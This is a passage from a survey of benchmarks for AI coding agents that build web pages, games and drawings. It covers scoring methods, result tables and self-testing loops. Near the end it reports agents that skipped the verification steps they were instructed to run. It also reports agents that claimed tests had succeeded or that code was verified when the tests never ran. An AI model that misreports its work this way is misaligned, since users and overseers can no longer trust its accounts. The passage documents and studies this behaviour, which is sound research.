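Tran and colleagues classified the failed workflows in applications that had started successfully:

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Missing feature | 46.7% | The specification asks for comments, but the page has none |
| Login or user roles | 20.4% | A new user cannot sign up |
| Blocking a permitted action | 14.8% | A database rule stops users from saving their own posts |
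| Display or navigation | 6.0% | The user cannot get from one page to another |
| Wrong data | 1.9% | The application saves an incorrect value |
| Other | 10.2% | |

The classification covers all 16 models in the March paper, including some that scored below 20%, so missing features may account for a smaller share of failures now. The recurring faults in JoyFrontBench are subtler. The required views usually exist, but they become inconsistent with each other after the user changes something.

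The database rules in the third row control which users can read or change each record. An agent that makes them too strict locks out legitimate users, even if the form and the "Save" button work.

Vals AI also found problems in how agents work. One common mistake was to give the frontend the database's address only when the application started. The build tool needs the address earlier, when it bundles the page, so the finished page could not reach the database. Stronger models found the cause, while weaker ones could stay stuck on it for many steps. Some agents kept editing files until time ran out and left the application broken. Others submitted their work early, with plenty of steps left to test and repair it.

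### Recent results on WebGen-Bench

WebGen-Bench has also tested recent models, and their scores are much lower. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WebViSE*, ran all 647 test cases. A case that passes earns one point and a case that partly passes earns half a point. The share of cases that fully passed, calculated from the published counts, is also shown here:

| Model | WebGen-Bench score | Fully passed | Partly passed |
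|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 58.1% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 55.3% | 36.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 53.5% | 31.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 50.4% | 30.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% | 27.5% | 37.6% |

The half points decide first place. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the highest score, but Claude Opus 5 fully passed more cases.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results on the same 647 cases. GLM-5.3 scored 26.5%, about half its score in WebViSE, while GPT-6 Astra scored 43.2% and the older Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55.3%. The agents had to start from an empty folder, in a harness called Bolt.diy. The grading probably differed too, since only 11.9% of GLM-5.3's cases partly passed, compared with 40.2% in WebViSE.

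Which of those two models ranks higher also depends on the benchmark. When Meng and colleagues tested them on WebRISE, GPT-6 Astra led 66.4 to 50.7. WebGen-Bench scores are therefore useful for comparing models within one study, but they don't reliably estimate how often a model's sites work.

### Which of the newest models have results?

All ten models that led Code Arena at the end of November have Vibe Code Bench scores, as do Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo 1.0 and Mistral Large 4. The stricter tests of whole applications cover far fewer of them. Qiao and colleagues did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4 Max, or any model from Anthropic, Google or the GPT-6 series. The two WebGen-Bench studies did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or any Gemini 4 model. The 51.5% success rate in JoyFrontBench therefore describes models that were strong in the summer of 2026, and the current leaders might do considerably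 better on the same problems.

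## How well do models match a given design, and draw and animate in code?

Someone who asks for a budget dashboard in words will accept many different layouts, but a designer who gives the agent a finished picture of one expects the same layout, colours, spacing and text. A program can compare the finished page with the picture, but each method of comparison misses certain faults.

### Measuring closeness to a design

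The simplest method compares the two pictures pixel by pixel. Zhang and colleagues' survey of image-to-code systems gives a missing "Buy" button as a typical fault. Leaving out a 120-by-40-pixel button changes at most 0.2% of a 1920-by-1080 screenshot, so the score hardly falls. If the whole page sits a few pixels too low, the score falls much more because the edges of every letter and box stop lining up, although most people wouldn't notice the shift.

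Another method uses CLIP, a model that turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar content. CLIP tolerates small shifts but is poor at judging how things are arranged. *SVGFaith* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on drawings in SVG, a format that describes shapes in code. Each of its 1,842 test cases had two drawings for one description or two descriptions for one drawing, and only one of the two was right. CLIP and three similar measures chose correctly at least 78.9% of the time when the fault was a wrong object, but at most 67.2% of the time when it was a wrong position or an attribute on the wrong object. Guessing would give 50%.

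A program can also match individual elements and compare their position, text and colour, as Design2Code does with blocks of text. This detects missing labels, but it penalises sensible rearrangements and doesn't check whether buttons work.

Finally, a judge model can compare the two pictures and allow for harmless differences, but it too is weak on arrangement. *SVGEval* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models were fairly good at judging whether a drawing fitted its description and looked attractive, but struggled to judge its geometry and layout. A judge may therefore miss uneven spacing that a designer would want fixed.

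### VISTA: the right element in the right place

*VISTA* compares a model's output with the design and also tests how that output behaves. The designs come from Figma, a program for designing interfaces, and cover ten applications, including a chat service and an online shop. Annotators marked 3,253 interactive elements on the 128 pages, along with 458 anchor points, which are distinctive elements, such as a search box, that serve as fixed references.

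The agent builds the application, and a program lines up each finished page with its design, correcting for overall shifts and stretching. It then looks for each important element near its intended place and gives it a location score:

| Best match on the finished page | Location score |
|---|---:|
| The two boxes overlap by at least 30% | 1 |
| They overlap by at least 10% | 0.6 |
| Their centres are within 150 pixels | 0.3 |
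| Their centres are within 600 pixels | 0.15 |
| Only the text is similar | 0.1 |
| No match | 0 |

Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The program then tries the element and scores its behaviour from 0 to 1. For example, a link must lead to another page, and a text field must accept text. The final score is the average of location × behaviour over all the important elements.

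Suppose the dashboard has three buttons. One works and is in the right place (1 × 1 = 1), one works but is 100 pixels away (0.3 × 1 = 0.3), and one is in the right place but does nothing (1 × 0 = 0). The dashboard scores 0.43, although two of its three buttons work. Multiplying keeps the average low because an element's product can't exceed the lower of its two scores, so a score of 0.27 can mean that more than 27% of the application works.

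In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the *VISTA Leaderboard* with 0.274, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (0.263), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.248) and GPT-5.5 (0.205). The benchmark has only ten applications and counts a failed one as zero, so a single failure lowers a model's score by about 10%. Fable 5's lead of 0.011 over Opus 4.8 could come from scoring 0.11 higher on one application.

The leaderboard tracks some models across versions of their harness. Sonnet 4.6 improved with each of three Claude Code versions released between February and May. All three GPT models scored lower with the 26 May version of Codex than with the 30 April version. With so few applications, one extra failure could explain much of the drop. The harness version also complicates comparisons between models, since Fable 5 ran in a newer version of Claude Code than Opus 4.8.

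*VISTA* treats the score as a way to rank systems, not as an absolute measure of correctness, partly because pages with a rearranged layout or unusual controls can receive partial credit.

In an earlier experiment with four models, a design helped agents put elements in the right places but hardly helped them make the elements work. When agents received screenshots and the design's structure in addition to text, the average location score rose from 0.489 to 0.600, while the behaviour score rose only from 0.315 to 0.329.

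The same experiment shows that visual similarity can be misleading. GPT-5.5's pages had the highest CLIP similarity to the designs, at 0.853, but the lowest behaviour and combined scores. Claude Opus ranked first on behaviour and on the combined score, though it was third of four on CLIP similarity, at 0.764.

### RefCraft: borrowing from other pages

Customers often have no finished design but can point to existing pages they like. *RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks of this kind. Each has a written request and screenshots of one to five reference pages, with some screenshots taken after scrolling, hovering or clicking. In one task, the agent builds a page where boat owners can get a repair quote. The agent should borrow heavy headings from one reference page and white cards from another, and avoid the dark colours of a third.

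The agent never receives the reference pages' code. The researchers also made 100 of the 744 pages deliberately unusual, so that a model could not match them just by producing its usual style. Without the reference pages, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 52.1 to 17.3.

Each task has about 40 keypoints, which are separate requirements that a judge can check. Many concern something hidden when the page opens, such as the contents of a menu, so a program works out which controls to use and takes screenshots of up to eight such states. It also tries narrower windows, empty lists, lists of 300 rows and an 80-character word, since a layout that looks good with sample data can break with real data. Browser measurements settle about 13% of the keypoints. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the rest from the screenshots and measurements, without seeing the code.

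The score for a task is the lowest of three numbers: the average over all keypoints, the completion rate of the weakest essential function, and how well the page follows its references. A page with 85, 100 and 40 gets 40. These are the averages over the 300 tasks:

| Model | Overall | Keypoints | Essential functions | Following references |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.1 | 75.7 | 94.9 | 57.9 |
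| Qwen3.8-Max | 49.0 | 73.9 | 85.6 | 62.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.8 | 73.0 | 81.2 | 66.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.6 | 72.7 | 85.0 | 61.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 61.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 42.6 | 71.2 | 83.6 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.1 | 71.2 | 71.7 | 53.5 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.1 | 69.0 | 56.6 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0 | 61.5 | 33.4 | 65.0 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks first overall because the essential functions of its pages nearly always work, although six models follow the references better. xAI's Grok 4.6 follows them best. Gemini 3.1 Pro is second at this but last overall, because its pages so often fail at an essential function. The ranking does not include the newest leaders in Code Arena, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

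The top models are close. GPT-6 Astra beat Qwen3.8-Max on 38.3% of tasks and lost on 37.0%. The gaps between models also depend on the harness. On a sample of 32 tasks, GPT-6 Astra led Kimi K3 by one point in OpenCode, the harness used for the main results, and by almost ten points in Codex.

Scores were 42.3 points higher when the judge gave each page a single overall rating instead of making separate, detailed checks. Part of that difference comes from no longer taking the lowest of three numbers, but the judge may also have missed faults that the separate checks would have caught. With only screenshots, the judge could not decide 437 of 918 checks of essential functions, compared with 26 when it also had measurements and records of the page in use.

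Ten web development experts graded 100 of the pages. Their average scores correlated with the automatic ones at about 0.75, but agreement was weaker on visual style than on specific attributes such as colour. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the judge and one of the models tested, which could have biased the results. However, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 produced similar score patterns when they judged the sample of 32 tasks.

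The ranking of the models closely matched Arena's leaderboard for building pages from images, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Voters and detailed checks therefore largely agree on which models are better at this work, though the comparison covers at most nine models, so a few changes in rank would noticeably alter the correlation. The best model averages only 52 out of 100.

### Which visual faults persist?

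Colours are now mostly right. *RefCraft* breaks down how well the nine models met requirements for different aspects of a page:

| Aspect | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Colours | 92.4 |
| Layout | 83.1 |
| Components, such as cards and buttons | 82.2 |
| Typography | 76.1 |
| Overall visual character | 58.8 |
| Interaction | 43.6 |

A model can take a colour directly from a screenshot, but the overall character of a page depends on many choices that have to suit each other, and interaction depends on states that a single screenshot does not show.

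Models are also worse at adapting a feature than at copying it. They scored 82.4 when asked to copy something from a reference and 75.5 when asked to keep some of its qualities in a new setting. They scored 98.9 when asked to avoid a feature, probably because almost any other design would satisfy the request.

Some large layout faults are easy to miss without the reference. A request for a news timeline called for two columns of pictures and text across the full width, but Kimi K3 put the stories in one narrow column in the centre. The page was polished and all its essential functions worked, so a voter who saw only the result might consider it good.

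Grok 4.6 built a step sequencer, a tool for arranging musical beats, that followed its references, but the save function did not keep the user's edits. Pages for data and monitoring, the group closest to the budget dashboard, had the lowest average score of eight groups, at 33.7. Personal pages and portfolios had the highest, at 44.7.

### Drawing in code

Models also draw icons, diagrams and illustrations by writing code. An SVG file might contain this line, which draws a red circle:

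```svg
<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="red"/>
```

A person can later change the circle's colour or size without redrawing the picture. But the model has to work out from numbers where each shape will appear, and to edit a crowded drawing, it has to find the right line of code among many similar ones.

*Vector-Bench* (Gupta and Hebbar, 2026) tested 34 models on repairing the code of 40 damaged drawings without changing anything else. In a picture of a railway station, for example, the amber signal had gone dark, a train door was too far to the right and a cable sagged. Each drawing needed about five repairs on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, getting 15.0% of its drawings fully correct.

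This figure partly reflects the test's limits on answer length, which cut off 40% of Sonnet 5's attempts. Only 25 of its 40 drawings were valid files, and six of those (24%) were fully correct. Length was not the only difficulty, since Tencent's HY 3 returned a valid file every time but succeeded on only 7.5% of the drawings. Models also had only one attempt, whereas a coding agent could look at the result and correct a few lines.

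Models' original drawings can be hard to recognise. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing, gave GPT-5.6 Luna's SVG drawings an average of 0.40 for recognisability, compared with 0.53 for drawings by people. Luna's ideas were also repetitive, with the word "cosmic" in 79 of its 150 titles.

Pixel art, the blocky style of older video games, suits code better because the model can set the colour of each square directly. *PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had 12 model configurations each create or edit 100 pictures by writing, running and revising a Python program. The largest new pictures were 256 by 256 squares. Ten people with professional art backgrounds ranked all 1,200 results without knowing which model had made them, and nine put GPT-6 Astra first overall.

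The rankings show that a model can draw well in code without an image generator. They do not establish that Astra's pictures would satisfy a professional artist, because they only compare the models with each other. Seeing the rendered pictures helped Astra mainly with editing. When it had to read them as grids of characters instead, its editing score from an automatic judge fell from 88.0 to 77.8, while its score for new pictures barely changed.

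### Simulations and browser games

A page with animations or simulations can look right in every screenshot and still behave wrongly. *I-WebGenBench*, whose tasks come from scientific papers, therefore tests whether an application responds to the user as well as whether it compiles.

Games make similar demands and add rules, scores and endings. *WebGameBench* (2026) tested 14 configurations of coding agents on 111 browser games. A browser agent played each finished game and labelled it excellent, usable or unusable. The best configuration had a usable rate of 76.9% but an excellent rate of 20.2%. The usable rate is encouraging for someone who wants a quick prototype, but most of the games would need more work before release.

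Three-dimensional games are harder still. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 tasks in 14 genres. Each task is based on part of a popular commercial game, such as a fight with a single monster. The agent started with an empty folder and had to find or make its own 3D models. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the coding model and harness.

The researchers measured the results in four ways. Functional tests ran the game's code to check it against its specification, without using the screen output. A judge model scored the 3D presentation by comparing recordings of the game with reference games. It also rated playability, which includes how the game responds to controls and whether the player knows what to do next. People also played two anonymous games made for the same task and voted between them. The last column below is a model's expected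 win rate against an average opponent.

| Model and harness | Functional tests | 3D presentation | Playability | Players' preference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi CLI | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5.3 in Zcode | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra did equally well on the functional tests, but players strongly preferred Astra's games, perhaps partly because of how they looked. Kimi K3 used an average of 13 downloaded 3D models per game, far more than the other coding models. Bai and colleagues suggest that downloaded 3D models are hard to fit together because each has its own scale and orientation.

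Players liked GLM-5.3's games more than Kimi K3's, even though GLM-5.3 scored much lower for presentation, so looks don't fully explain their preferences. The judge saw short, silent recordings of selected moments, while players had a whole session to get bored or frustrated. Votes can therefore reflect aspects of quality that functional tests and model judges miss, at least when voters have used what they are judging. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each ran in their own harness, so the results don't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

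Controls were the most common weakness. In 86% of the games, the judge rated the response to the player's actions lower than the clarity of menus, prompts and stage changes. In about half of GLM-5.3's games, the controls were so poor that a player could not tell whether a key press had registered. Menus resemble the web pages that models often build, whereas a sword stroke requires input, camera, animation and hit detection to work together within a fraction of a second.

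## Do models improve their work by looking at it and using it?

By playing a game before delivering it, a coding agent could notice that a sword doesn't respond to a key press. Self-testing means that the agent checks its own running page, by taking screenshots or by using the page, before it finishes. For the budget dashboard, the loop could go like this:

1. The agent starts the application and opens the page in a browser.
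2. It takes a screenshot, or adds an expense and watches the total.
3. It compares the result with the request.
4. If something is wrong, it changes the code.
5. It starts the page again and repeats the check.
6. It stops when it finds nothing more to fix or reaches its limit on time or steps.

The loop can fail if the agent never opens the page, approves it when it is broken, breaks something that worked, or skips the check after its last change.

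*WebGen-Agent*, from 2025, describes a harness that automates this loop. The coding model writes files, and the harness installs the packages, starts the site and returns any error messages. If the site starts, a separate vision model describes a screenshot of the opening page, scores its appearance and suggests improvements. Once the coding model accepts the appearance, a browser agent tests the functions in the request. The loop ends when the site passes this test or after 20 rounds. In one run, the browser agent clicked "Add New Link" 13 times with no response, and the coding model then began repairing the button.

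The harness also stores every version of the site. After five rounds in a row with errors, it returns to the best earlier version. At the end, it delivers the version with the highest score for function, using appearance to break ties.

### What each kind of check can reveal

| Check | Faults it can reveal in the dashboard | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A blank page, or a table that covers the form | A "Save" button that does nothing |
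| Recording of the page loading | A chart that appears too early or moves in jerks | Anything that happens only after a click |
| Use | A wrong total, or entries that vanish on reload | Anything the agent doesn't try |

In another *WebGen-Agent* run, the opening page of a food distribution site scored 5 for looks. The browser agent then ran into a blank page while using the site, and the site scored 1 for function.

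Recordings can show animation errors that screenshots miss. On one portfolio page, the owner's name was supposed to appear letter by letter, but GLM 5.3 Flash made whole words fade in. A screenshot taken after the animation finished could look the same either way.

An agent that tests its repair by using the software finds more faults if it also tries related actions. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an object inside a frame did not resize properly. GPT-6 Astra repaired this, then dragged the object beyond the frame and found that doing so deselected it. It repaired that fault too and repeated the test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also repaired the resizing, but left the selection fault in the code they submitted.

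### Repairing games by playing them

Chi and colleagues tested whether using an application helps an agent repair it. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna the games in which users had found broken requirements, and a list of those requirements. Luna had five rounds to repair each game and check its own work. In one condition it checked only the code, and in the other it also played the game.

The more capable GPT-5.6 Sol then judged the results. Luna had repaired 75.5% of the broken requirements when it played the games and 55.4% when it worked from the code alone, and it did better by playing from the first round onward.

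No humans checked these final verdicts. Sol judged by playing, which might have favoured the agent that also played, but the advantage remained when Sol judged from the code alone. In the earlier test, Sol missed 29% of the broken requirements and recognised 92% of the working ones. If it made errors at the same rates here, the true repair rates would be about 74% and 42%, a larger advantage than its verdicts showed.

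The experiment covers only part of the self-testing problem. Luna knew which requirements were broken, whereas an agent that has just built a game has to find the faults itself. The repair rate also counts only requirements that were broken at the start, so it doesn't show whether a repair broke something else. Both conditions had five rounds, but a round with play needs more calls to the model.

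### Seeing the target and seeing the result

*CUA-SWE* reports more mixed results. It has 105 software tasks, including 36 on web applications and 29 on games. In one condition, agents could read and edit code, run programs and write their own tests. In the other, they could also take screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. Fixed tests checked whether the agent had made the requested change and kept existing functions working.

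| Model | Web, code only | Web, with screen | Games, code only | Games, with screen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.8% | 66.7% | 17.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 58.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.2% | 55.6% | 13.8% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 30.6% | 55.6% | 10.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19.4% | 47.2% | 13.8% | 17.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.7% | 27.8% | 3.4% | 20.7% |
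| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 3.4% |

Sonnet 5's zero is misleading. With the screen, 18 of its web repairs passed the tests, compared with 3 without it, but all 18 failed a separate check on how the agent used its tools.

The other gains on web tasks were large, but they came mainly from tasks where some requirements were outside the code, for example in a drawing that the application displayed. An agent without access to the screen could not see what it was supposed to build. When the instructions and code contained all the requirements, screen access made almost no difference on average, though the effect varied between models.

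This seems to conflict with Chi and colleagues' result, in which an agent that already had a list of requirements still gained 20 points from playing. The studies used different tasks and models. The code-only agents in *CUA-SWE* could also run the program and test it with scripts, which may have caught many of the faults that other agents would find by looking.

*AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the benefit of seeing the target page from the benefit of seeing the model's own result. The model is given a video of a real web page and the page's images, and must copy the page, including the animations that play when it loads. The benchmark has 124 pages. Four scores measure how the page looks when still and four measure how its parts move, each from 0 to 1.

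The first experiment compared three coding agents against the same models writing the page in a single reply. The agents received either the video or still frames from it, two per second.

| Agent and model | With still frames | With the video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.8 Max | 4.3–24.7% higher on all eight scores | 9.7–36.1% higher on all eight |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | Lower on all eight | 7.9–21.7% higher on all eight |
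| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Lower on six | Lower on seven |

Working as an agent therefore didn't reliably help. One possible reason, based on Codex's logs, is that Codex often shrank the frames and combined several into one image, for example nine, which could hide small details and changes. Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies, on Codex only. They told it to also inspect each frame at full size, and later added a tool for recording its own page so that it could compare the recording with the original video.

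| Remedy | Change in scores for looks | Change in scores for motion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inspecting frames at full size | +7.3% to +22.0% | +11.6% to +15.6% |
| Then also recording its own page | −0.3% to +2.5% | +4.0% to +7.0% |

Looking more closely at the target helped more than looking at the result. Looking at the result mainly improved motion, where scores were low to begin with, so the gain was only about 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. With both remedies, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did better than a single reply from the newer GPT-6 Sol on all eight scores. Zhang and colleagues designed the closer look at the target after studying Codex's mistakes on this benchmark, so it may help less elsewhere.

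### Which parts of the loop help?

*WebGen-Agent* tested successive versions of its loop on WebGen-Bench, and each row below adds one part to the row above it. The results for the full loop match those of DeepSeek-V3.

| Harness | Functional score | Appearance score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error messages only | 45.9% | 3.0 |
| Screenshots | 46.6% | 3.6 |
| Use by a browser agent | 49.9% | 3.4 |
| Going back after repeated errors | 51.2% | 3.7 |
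| Delivering the best version | 52.6% | 3.8 |

Screenshots mainly improved appearance, while having a browser agent use the site mainly improved function. Appearance got slightly worse when the agent was added, probably because some functional repairs damaged the layout or caused errors. Going back to earlier versions more than made up for this drop. Each step made a small difference (3.3 points is about 21 of the 647 test cases), and some of the differences could be due to chance.

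The paper's headline gains are much larger. DeepSeek-V3 scored 20.8% in the older harness, Bolt.diy, and 32 points higher with the full loop. But it gained 25 of those points in the new harness with only error messages as feedback, so most of the improvement came from other differences between the harnesses, not from looking at the page or using it.

*Rendering-in-the-Loop* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division. Its system copies an interactive page from a video of someone using it. After the coding model writes a first version, a program repeats the person's actions in a browser and takes a screenshot after each one. If an action fails, the program skips the rest, because a user would be stuck at that point too. A critic model compares the screenshots with the original and writes repair instructions, and the coding model carries them out. The process runs for three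 rounds.

| Coding model, with Kimi K2.6 as critic | Single reply | After the loop |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with extra training | 42.8% | 57.5% |

The scores come from IWR-Bench and combine how well the page works with how closely it resembles the original. Guo and colleagues removed parts of the loop to find the source of the small Qwen model's ten-point gain. When the model had no evidence from the running page and rewrote the whole page each round, it still scored 45.5%, so about half of the gain came from Kimi's criticism and the repeated attempts. Editing parts of the page instead of rewriting it added 1.6 points, evidence from the running page added 1.4, and continuing from the best version so far added 1.8.

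The critic's ability mattered too. When a trained copy of the small Qwen model replaced Kimi as critic, the untrained Qwen model reached only 45.1%. Gains from self-testing may depend on a model's ability to recognise faults as well as repair them.

The loop also had an advantage that most builders lack, because it repeated the actions from the reference video, which are the same ones the benchmark tests. When someone asks for a dashboard in one sentence, the agent has to decide which actions to test.

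### Repairs that break something else

An agent can fix a visible fault and create several others. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LiveWorkspace* for pages that GPT-5.2 copied from screenshots. The model received one round of feedback on the same first version, which averaged 91.2 on Design2Code's scores for resemblance to the original.

| Feedback | Differences corrected | Newly faulty elements per page | Resemblance afterwards |
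|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Screenshot | 34.0% | 14.6 | 91.6 |
| Written list of differences | 46.3% | 4.9 | 91.9 |
| List with locations in the code | 53.8% | 5.1 | 93.1 |

With a screenshot, the model has to work out which element is wrong, how far out of place it is and which line of code controls it. The LiveWorkspace harness instead measures the page and can report, for example, that a box starts 87 pixels from the left edge when it should start at 51.

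The number of new faults may overstate the damage a user would see. An element counts as faulty if it is missing or differs by more than a small tolerance, and colours must match exactly. The harness also infers the intended sizes and positions from the screenshot, sometimes wrongly. A separate program computes the resemblance score, which also shows that the structured feedback worked better. Neither measure shows whether the repairs broke any buttons.

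In the full test, LiveWorkspace scored 93.6 on Design2Code. A version of GPT-5.2 with the same number of model calls scored 91.8. It used a written analysis of the design and up to three rounds of screenshot feedback, but scored just 0.6 points higher than a single reply (91.2).

Keeping earlier versions limits the damage from a bad repair only if a test detects the problem. *Bowerbird* (2026) looks for "silent regressions" by running functional and visual checks when the agent finishes coding and again after every later edit. These checks need a stable environment, because the researchers found that a different font configuration alone changed the height of pages, which a visual check would wrongly flag as damage.

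### When do more rounds stop helping?

The first few rounds bring most of the gain. Guo and colleagues ran their loop for four rounds, and the first three produced 95.3% of the total improvement. The fourth added about a tenth as much as the first. They tracked the score of the best version so far, which could not fall even if a later edit made the page worse.

Xiao and colleagues found that improvement stopped even earlier. In a test on 50 pages, LiveWorkspace raised the resemblance score from 90.7 to about 92.2 in the first round, and the score stayed there through four more rounds. With screenshot feedback, the score went up and down in later rounds.

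Those five rounds used an average of about 29,000 tokens per page. In another test on 50 pages, writing a page in a single reply used about 2,500 tokens. Using the page can cost more than taking screenshots. Chi and colleagues call cost one of the biggest obstacles to this approach, which is why they mostly used Luna instead of a stronger model to operate the applications.

Frequent checking can also be a sign of trouble. On the web tasks in *CUA-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra received a median of 7.5 images when it succeeded and 19 when it failed. For Claude Code with Opus 5, the medians were 7 and 32. The extra images probably didn't cause the failures, since an agent that can't find a fault will keep looking.

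The timing of the last check is more informative. Wang and colleagues reviewed a sample of attempts in detail and noted whether the agent tested the relevant behaviour on screen after its final edit. On web tasks, the estimated success rate was 45.8% with this check and 5.7% without it. For games, the rates were 16.6% and 12.8%. The samples were small (only seven web attempts lacked the check), and agents may be more likely to skip the check when they are already failing. Still, a final check takes little effort, and a late edit can break something that worked before.

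### Models that cannot read images

A coding model that can't read images can still use visual feedback if another model describes the images in text. In *WebGen-Agent*, DeepSeek-V3 used descriptions written by a vision model with 32 billion parameters. Replacing that vision model with GPT-4o did not improve the results.

LiveWorkspace gives the coding model a detailed written description of the design, including positions, colours, text and groupings. DeepSeek-V4 scored 92.7 for resemblance on Design2Code with its first version, using only this description. GPT-5.2 scored 91.2 working directly from the screenshot. But GPT-5.2 had helped write the description, so DeepSeek-V4 still depended on a model that could process images.

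The account can pass on mistakes. Recovered text matched exactly in 93.3% of cases, but only 41.2% of element sizes were within the tolerance. A model that works only from the account cannot detect when a box is the wrong size.

### What agents do when nobody makes them look

Most of these experiments put the check into the harness or gave the agent convenient tools for it. An agent working more freely may not look at its work, even if its instructions tell it to. In *VISTA*, agents were instructed to read the design's screenshot before writing each page and to compare the finished page with the design. In 44.5% of runs, the logs contain no sign that the agent opened the screenshot, and in 73.0% it skipped the comparison. The runs date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer agents may be more careful.

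In a published Codex log from *AnimWeb-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol also returned its page without viewing it. It extracted frames from the video before writing the page, and still did not view the page when it inspected the original frames at full size. It viewed the page only in the version of the test that supplied the recording tool, and then revised it more than once.

Agents check their work more often when the screen is easily available. Wang and colleagues reviewed 32 web attempts in which an agent had access to the screen and edited the code. In 24 of them, the agent tested the relevant behaviour after its final edit, but in 13 of the 32, it started editing before it had seen the behaviour it was supposed to change. The sample was deliberately chosen to include both successes and failures, so these counts don't show how often agents do this in general.

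An agent whose log shows a "verification" phase may not have used the page it built. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026), every agent planned, wrote code, and then verified it, but verifying can mean just running a tool on the code.

The instructions built into a harness may influence how much an agent tests. *PhysCodeGym* (2026), which has agents reconstruct moving 3D scenes, compared the instructions in Codex and Claude Code. Codex's instructions explicitly encourage the agent to verify its work. The instructions in two versions of Claude Code stress honest reporting of failed tests and skipped steps, but the researchers found no equally broad instruction to test. In the two tasks they examined closely, Codex ran its successful final revisions and inspected the output. Two tasks are too few to show that the instructions were the reason, and in the Codex log from AnimWeb-Bench,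 the agent delivered a page without looking at it.

### Reports of tests that never ran

An agent's final message is weak evidence that the page works. In one *VISTA* run, an agent built a job board and wrote a script to test the login and the pages. The script stopped immediately because a download program was missing, but the agent still reported that the login and page checks had succeeded.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reviews earlier research in which agents claimed actions they did not perform, claimed successes they did not achieve, and overstated how much they tested. A report can also be wrong even when the work is good, for example if it describes a file's contents incorrectly.

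*AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared final reports with the logs. The logs did not support nine of the reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. Six of the nine unsupported reports came from tasks to build an agent from scratch. In four of those six, the builder said its code worked or had been verified, but the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, delivered a file that differed from every version it had run. These were not frontend tasks, but the same mistake is easy to make with a web page, by testing it, changing one more thing and reporting the earlier result.

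Using the application makes honest mistakes less likely. In the game experiment by Chi and colleagues, Luna's account of its repairs was closer to Sol's verdict when Luna had played the games than when it had only checked the code. This does not help if the agent reports a test it never ran. One recommendation from research on unfaithful reports is to tie every claim of success to a record of the commands, the code changes and a check of the resulting state.

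## How closely do arena rankings track end-to-end results?

Arena scores are most useful for judging which model is generally better, and less useful for judging which of two pages is better or whether a particular application works. They separate strong models from weak ones well, but they are less reliable for ordering the leaders, and they show very little about a single application.

### Measuring the agreement between two rankings

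The largest published comparison comes from WebCraftBench, which uses a browser agent to explore each application, then scores its looks, its usability and how well it meets the request. Liu and colleagues had 17 models each build 369 applications and compared the resulting ranking with Code Arena's on 10 September 2026. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.890.

They used Spearman's formula, which compares each model's place in one ranking with its place in the other:

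```text
rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in place) / (n × (n² − 1))
```

Here *n* is the number of models. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. If two rankings of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, those two models are each off by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

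With 17 models, a correlation of 0.890 means that a model's place typically differs by about two between the rankings. The squared differences in place add up to about 90, compared with an average of 816 for unrelated rankings, and the square root of 90/17 is about 2.3.

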